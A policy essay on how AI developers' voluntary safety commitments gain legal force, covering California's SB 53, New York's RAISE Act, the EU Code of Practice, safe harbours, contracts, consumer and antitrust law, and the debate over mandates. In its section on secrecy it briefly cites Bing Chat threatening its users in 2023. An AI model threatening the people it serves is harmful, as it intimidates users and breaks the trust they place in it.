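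Vague wording makes it easier for a company to claim it kept a promise and harder for others to enforce it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI conceded that its text was ambiguous. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would count as meeting it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. They also want commitments to fit the company, since it made little sense to ask firms that mostly don't develop models to promise better security for model weights.

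Even a precise promise is weak if the company can change it at will. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to represent the public interest. This is stricter than letting the chief executive decide alone. But Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders could find out that a promise was dropped only once it no longer applied. Requiring a few months' notice would give employees, customers and regulators time to object, while still letting companies correct their mistakes.

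## How can a voluntary promise become a legal duty?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The four-point commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" means that a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring the commitment. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) presented the agreement as self-policing.

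Voluntary promises can acquire legal force in several ways. A statute can oblige a company to follow its own published policy, or a regulator can accept compliance with an optional code as a way of meeting a binding duty. Some laws offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard. Customers and insurers can write a promise into a contract. General laws, such as those against deceiving consumers, also apply to what a company says about safety.

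Suppose a developer announces that it will not release a model capable of guiding a novice through making a dangerous virus unless the model has a filter that blocks such requests. Who can enforce that promise depends mostly on where the company states it and who relies on it.

### Publishing a framework and following it

California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The penalty clause in the California Legislature's final text covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the framework says that a model exceeding X must have Y, the attorney general can sue when the company breaks that promise. The state would have to show that the model exceeded X and lacked Y, but not that the release was dangerous.

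Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as turning a patchwork of self-regulation into a statutory system, and estimates that it covers five to eight companies. The law lists ten topics that a company's framework must address, including capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them, but sets no minimum for any topic, so each company still decides much of what it must do.

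New York and Illinois copied California's approach with small changes. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. SB 315, as passed by the Illinois Senate, uses California's wording, but its framework duty starts in 2028, together with a yearly outside audit.

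This arrangement rewards vague promises. A second developer might write, "We may delay the release of highly capable models if we judge our safeguards inadequate." If both companies then release equally dangerous models without a filter, the attorney general has a straightforward case against the company that named X and Y, but almost none against the other, which can say it judged its safeguards adequate. A lawyer would therefore advise either company to use the vaguer wording.

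The statutes offer some protection against vague frameworks. SB 53 also penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so the attorney general could argue that a framework without any real thresholds does not comply. That argument is weak in California, where describing an "approach" is easy. It is stronger in New York because the statute includes the words "in detail", and the state's new AI office can write regulations defining them. In Illinois, the auditor must check compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the list of topics, as well as whether the company kept its promises. These laws are not the only cause of vagueness, since most company frameworks were vague before any state required one.

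Another weakness is that a developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework. It could delete the sentence about X and Y on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that a company must follow the framework on its website. That is the more natural reading of a law about publication, but SB 53 does not settle the point. A company that kept telling people it was following the old version would also risk breaking the ban on misleading statements, though the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

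SB 53 can also make promises that companies made elsewhere enforceable. One of the ten topics a developer's framework must cover is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company that signed the White House commitment could hardly deny knowing of one such practice. If it wrote the commitment's promise of independent audits into its framework, California could enforce that promise, but nothing requires the company to include it.

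### A recognised way to comply with EU law

The duties behind the EU's Code of Practice bind every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signs. Signing gives a provider an accepted way to show that it meets them. The Commission confirmed the code for this purpose in August 2025. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

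A company that does not sign the code can use other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it has to persuade the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. The code therefore influences even companies that rejected it. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office as expecting a provider either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The AI Act doesn't make the chapters compulsory, so a non-signatory could object to being judged by that test.

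In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety chapter matters only for models with systemic risk, and many of the smaller signatories probably have no such models, so the number of signatories overstates the chapter's reach.

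People disagree about how voluntary this is. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline to sign, though it gives up the easier route.

The AI Act's code of practice gives companies less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The code gives no such presumption, so a signatory may still have to defend its methods. Under the Act, model providers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard covers their duties.

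Harmonised standards are voluntary, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that they form part of EU law (*James Elliott*, a case about building materials). Something similar may be happening to the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, examines the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the text as a lawyer would a statute, by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also applies *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read EU rules so that they have practical effect, and it ends with a detailed checklist.

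The report does not bind a court. But if officials read the whole code this way, loose wording in it will protect companies less than loose wording in a framework they wrote themselves. For example, a signatory could not easily satisfy the commitment by naming one executive responsible for safety, because the report separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

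The main weakness is that breaking the code is not itself an offence. The Commission would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act, for instance by failing to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55. A signatory that released a model above a risk threshold without the promised safeguard would find it hard to defend the release if its own framework called that risk unacceptable, but it could still argue that a different safeguard had reduced the risk enough.

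### Safe harbours

Safe harbours are older than AI regulation. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Texas has a similar provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. The act bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with intent to incite self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company is not liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

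This gives companies only a modest reason to adopt NIST's advice. A company can get the same protection without the framework, for example by discovering the violation through testing or user feedback. The safe harbour also removes little liability for a careful company, which is unlikely to commit the banned practices because most of them require intent. If a company does plead the defence, someone has to decide whether it "substantially" complied with the framework, which sets no threshold for compliance and which NIST does not certify companies against.

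Colorado's original AI act, from 2024, let companies base a defence on the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 if they also found and cured the violation. The defence covered a much more serious liability, for algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans, so it would have been more valuable. But Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, as Dhiman notes, and companies can no longer rely on the defence as the 2024 text set it out. A business that paid for certification mainly to get the defence risked the legislature changing the law.

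SB 53 contains a stricter version, limited to incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow that document counts as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it does so, but breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against any developer that opted in, though the developer can revoke its declaration and return to the state's rules.

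New York has almost the same clause. The Illinois Senate's text would let a developer meet the whole act this way, but only if the federal document also requires equivalent outside audits. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, would treat a developer as having met one of its requirements if the developer had a similar safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the legal basis for the Code of Practice.

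### Contracts and insurance

A customer can make a developer's promise legally binding by putting it in a contract. If a hospital's agreement with a developer includes the promise, the hospital can sue for breach, end the contract or claim its losses without a regulator's help. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* advises employers to ask suppliers whether they comply with SB 53, and predicts that suppliers will repeat the law's required disclosures in their own documents. In this way, a legal duty on a handful of developers could spread to companies that resell or build on their models.

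Governments are the most powerful customers. Dhiman reports that American agencies increasingly treat the NIST framework as a baseline when they buy AI. An executive order from July 2025 goes further by directing agencies to require political neutrality and accuracy in contracts for language models, and to charge the supplier the cost of removing a model if they end the contract over a breach. Those terms have little to do with catastrophic risk, but an agency could use the same kind of clause for a safety promise. The European Commission has published template clauses that public buyers can use to write many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into contracts, even before those requirements apply by law.

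Federal contractors are also subject to the False Claims Act. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, for example by hiding that it has broken an important term, can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who knows about the breach can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This gives an engineer who knows that Y was switched off a much stronger incentive to report it than anything in SB 53 does, but only if the promise mattered to the government's decision to pay.

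Insurers can apply pressure before anything goes wrong. An insurer may ask an applicant which safeguards it uses, charge more if they are weak, and refuse to pay a claim if the answer was false. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has built a standard for AI agents, with audits and tests, as a basis for cover. Other insurers avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a company has no cover, no insurer checks its safeguards. Insurers also could not pay for a true catastrophe.

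The basic problem with contracts is that the parties can agree to whatever they like. Most customers have little bargaining power against a leading developer, whose standard terms usually limit its liability. A contract also protects the customer, not the public, so a person made ill by a virus could not normally sue under the hospital's agreement. Both parties may even want weaker safeguards, or the customer may push for them. In early 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to cut the company out of its supply chain. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body such as the Defense Department.

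### Consumer law and the Public Citizen suit

A company that advertises a safety promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power for decades to enforce privacy policies, which many American companies first published voluntarily. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement.

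The seven years between the two dates show the limits of this route. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can fine the company only if it breaks that order. Deception law also works best while the promise is still public. If the developer left the sentence about X and Y on its website after releasing the model without Y, the sentence would be plainly false. If the developer had deleted it the week before the release, the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep its promise, or that customers had already paid because of it.

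California's unfair competition law is broader. It covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and plaintiffs can use it to sue over violations of other statutes, even those that give individuals no right to sue. Unlike the New York and Illinois AI laws, SB 53 does not expressly rule out private lawsuits, and it preserves remedies under existing law. A customer could therefore argue that a developer committed an unlawful practice by breaking its own framework. The developer would answer that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general. The customer would also have to show a loss of money or property, and could win only a court order and the return of money, not damages.

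On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws on unfair business practices. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

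This case differs from one about X and Y because it involves a warning rather than a promise. The warning is useful to the plaintiffs as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. The plaintiffs will probably face at least two obstacles. First, non-profits also need to have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to counter a harmful practice. Second, a judge may well think that the legislature should decide whether to halt a whole industry. The case was only three weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to say how a court will treat either point.

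If the suit succeeds, it could also discourage executives from warning the public, since such warnings would have supplied the evidence against their companies. SB 53's disclosure rules only partly limit this effect, because they don't require a chief executive to say publicly how likely a disaster is.

### Who could enforce the sentence about X and Y?

Suppose the developer releases a model above X in the United States and Europe in March 2027, and switches off Y for business customers because the filter blocks too many legitimate requests. For the table, suppose also that the developer has signed the Code of Practice and that the sentence appears wherever each route requires it.

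| Route | What gives the sentence force | Who could act | The company's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | It is in the published framework | Attorneys general of California and New York | The model did not really exceed X, or the framework had changed |
| Code of Practice | It states which risks the company accepts | European Commission | Other safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so there was no breach of the AI Act |
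| Texas safe harbour | It is part of the risk programme the company relies on | Texas attorney general, by contesting the defence in a case about a banned practice | It found the violation through testing, so it does not need the programme |
| Contract | A customer had it written into the agreement | That customer; under a federal contract, also the Justice Department or a whistleblower | The contract limits its liability, or the term did not matter to payment |
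| Consumer law | The company advertised it | FTC, state attorneys general, some local prosecutors, customers who lost money | It withdrew the claim in time, or nobody relied on it |

The table omits Illinois because its framework duty does not yet apply. Texas has the weakest enforcement of those listed, since no one there can sue a company for breaking the promise itself. The state can at most deny the company a defence in a case about something else.

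People injured by the virus do not appear in the table either, because none of these routes was designed for them. They could sue for negligence and show the jury the sentence as evidence that the company knew which precaution was reasonable. American courts often admit a company's internal rules for that purpose, although breaking such a rule does not by itself prove negligence. The victims would still have to prove that the model's help, rather than another source, made the attack possible.

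If the company had written that it "may" withhold a model when it judges its safeguards inadequate, most of the cases in the table would fail. The contract might still bind the company, because a customer with enough bargaining power can insist on its own wording.

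## Should more of these measures be mandatory?

Most of the ways of making developers' promises binding barely constrain a developer that promises little. Legislatures could close this gap by imposing more duties directly, but people who take the risks equally seriously disagree about whether they should.

### The case for mandates

A company that takes precautions can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a law that binds both removes this disadvantage. AI companies make this argument themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

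However, a law binds only companies within its jurisdiction. An American mandate would leave Chinese developers free to continue as before, so the race between companies might just become a race between countries. The EU partly avoids this problem by regulating anyone who sells a model there, but that does little about models that foreign companies use only internally.

Amodei also thinks competition can make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence. The effect is probably strongest for practices that cost little to copy. The same essay proposes legislation.

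Secrecy is another reason to legislate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers commonly warn that an engineer's email about a design fault could help an injured customer win in court. A duty to document would create a record of dangers that might otherwise go unrecorded and so be missing from any voluntary report.

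Companies can reply that they already disclose a lot, and that some details would help rivals move faster. OpenAI published internal measurements of its models' training in November 2026, which was a real sacrifice according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted much of METR's study to avoid helping competitors. The risk of helping rivals is a good argument against publishing everything, but not against showing it to a regulator in confidence.

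Finally, the people at risk may never have agreed to anything, and they can't normally enforce a developer's contracts with its customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The best argument against mandatory measures is that liability law already lets people outside a contract sue, without legislators having to guess which precautions will matter. That works for ordinary injuries, but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the company can pay.

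### The case against mandates

Many opponents of early regulation think the evidence is too thin. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would depart from existing regulation only once researchers understand the marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei explains that he took a similar view of 2023 and 2024. He argues that nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have missed the most important ones.

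Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Amodei changed his position in June 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model convinced him that serious risks had arrived. But legislators can know that a danger is real without knowing which test measures it, and Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder.

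Even a good rule can quickly become outdated. In June, Amodei wanted mandatory testing modelled on aircraft safety. By September he was convinced that companies also had to slow down, and in November he proposed legal "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors. A bill based on his June essay would have been inadequate by his own standards within three months. Legislators can reduce this problem by putting a broad duty in the statute and letting another body revise the details, as the EU did with its Code of Practice, but this makes the statute vaguer.

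Compliance also takes time from people who could be making models safer. Amodei feared that early laws would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements", and few companies have many specialists who can both run dangerous-capability tests and write them up. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation usually costs far less than restrictions on products, and that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome work on their list. If so, a mandate adds little work for those companies. It could still do harm if the law named a poor test and they had to repeat it every year.

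Mandatory measures could burden smaller firms the most. ACT's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (2025), from a trade association for app developers, argues that some transparency rules are effectively impossible for any but the largest companies to follow, and so give those companies "competitive moats". The American frontier laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their main duties for large developers. The objection applies more strongly to the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which have no revenue threshold. But exempting small companies is also risky, because one of them could build a dangerous model.

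Business groups also warn that strict rules will drive developers away. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, said the state's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk". But the bill would have applied to companies doing business in California, according to the news report *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*. A developer that moved its head office to Texas would still have had to comply unless it gave up its Californian customers. The warning is more credible if investors can back a rival in another country that sells mainly outside California.

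### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom had to weigh most of these arguments in September 2024, when he decided whether to sign SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune. It would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

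The industry was mostly hostile to the bill. Even Anthropic wrote only that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" and that it was not certain of this, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Several of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

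Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill targeted only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

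The complaint about size is less convincing now because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also selects models by computation and doesn't consider the setting in which people use them. Newsom probably accepted SB 53 because it requires less of developers. According to CSIS, he had also commissioned an expert report in the meantime, which emphasised transparency.

| Element of SB 1047 | What the later laws did with it |
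|---|---|
| Written safety plan that the developer must follow | California, New York and Illinois kept it |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | All three kept it |
| Test based on the cost of training | All three use computation, with a revenue test for the main duties |
| Yearly outside audit | Only Illinois kept it, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut a model down | All three dropped it |
| Duties on companies that supply computing power | All three dropped them |
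| Liability for harm or imminent threats | All three dropped it; they penalise failures to disclose, report or follow the plan |
| State Board of Frontier Models | California dropped it; New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services |

Legislators kept the duties that make a company describe its plan and follow it, but mostly dropped those that would have let an outsider judge the plan or punish the company for its results. Mowshowitz argued at the time, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, that the bill mostly asked developers to have a policy, disclose it and keep to it. If that is right, the core of the bill survived. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, complained that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". California had no such restrictions until SB 53 took effect fifteen months later.

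### Between a promise and a ban

SB 53 is a compromise, because it compels disclosure but lets each company choose its methods. Amodei supported such laws as a first stage, after which legislators could use companies' reports to learn which risks were real and write narrow rules about those. This was a sensible plan for 2025, but it only works if legislators act on what they learn, and until they do, companies continue to choose their own methods.

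A law could instead base duties on what a model can do, regardless of its training cost. This would address Newsom's point about small models. But nobody knows which duties apply until the model is tested, so the law also needs a simple rule about who must test. Casper and colleagues defend computation thresholds for this purpose, at least until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The Code of Practice already combines the two methods, although each company sets the level of risk it will accept.

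Amodei would take that last choice away from the company. He wants the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval. The comparison is more helpful on who should decide than on how, because aircraft inspectors have agreed standards, which frontier AI still lacks. A regulator could be as unsure as Anthropic was about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and might have to defend its decision in court.

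Casper and colleagues offer a more general rule about how much evidence a legislature needs. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition facts to be printed is about process. Thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule quickly, because the rule would help produce the missing evidence.

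They list fifteen such measures, including registering models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting computing resources and documenting how to shut a model down. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government AI institute. The American state laws have since added several. None of the seven jurisdictions they studied let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers. They think such comparisons would push companies to match the industry's best practice.

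Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because by the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk is still indirect. But their rule doesn't depend on the parallel, since even someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely could support a cheap measure that would help show who is right.

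A bigger difficulty is that reports are useful as evidence only if they are true. Requirements for outside audits are process rules too, but legislators have repeatedly removed them from bills. That seems like a mistake, because a legislature can require an independent check of a company's account without knowing which safeguards work. The case for mandatory audits is therefore stronger than the case for prescribing particular safeguards.

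### Agreed limits on capability

Companies could also try to deal with careless rivals by agreeing on rules among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers accept shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

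They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 2.1.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing his company's loss figures and offering to collaborate. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game and that limiting it would push developers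 towards more reinforcement learning. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz still prefers loss to computation alone as a measure, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing.

The proposal has few means of enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders can't measure the loss of a model they have never seen, so detecting a breach would depend on evaluators working inside the company. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They could report a breach but not punish it. California could sue under SB 53 only if the company had written the limit into its safety framework.

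### The antitrust problem

In the United States, competitors that agree to hold back their products can also break antitrust law. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this risk could deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly help. Ten months later, on 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

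The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads of the other three companies publicly supported it. They argue that a slower pace would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

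The plaintiffs will have to prove an actual agreement, and public statements of support may not be enough. If they succeed, the outcome will depend largely on how the court classifies the agreement. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the effects on competition. Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

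Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An article in Lawfare suggests a smaller step, guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies share test results, but it would help less with an agreed slowdown, which restricts competition much more directly.

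AI developers that agree to limit their pace risk punishment under antitrust law for keeping the agreement, but face no penalty for breaking it. Officials can investigate the agreement, and customers can sue for three times their losses. A statute that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with each other. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for limits on pace than for measures a company can safely adopt alone.

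### The Manchester Compact

Governments can bind developers in several countries at once, which companies can't do by private agreement. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

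The G20 is a promising forum because its members include the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement could cover nearly all the leading developers. But it has no inspectors and no court. Unless the compact creates them, each government would have to check its own companies and report honestly what it found. A government that believed it was in a race would have the same reason as a company to overlook a breach.

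Amodei also wants global coordination but acknowledges that verification would be difficult. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. This could be a start, though each side would presumably decide what to report.

The compact would also leave punishment to national law, and Britain has few laws yet that could provide it. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. Until Parliament passes such a bill, a developer that ignored the compact in Britain would risk little more than one that ignored the Seoul commitments.
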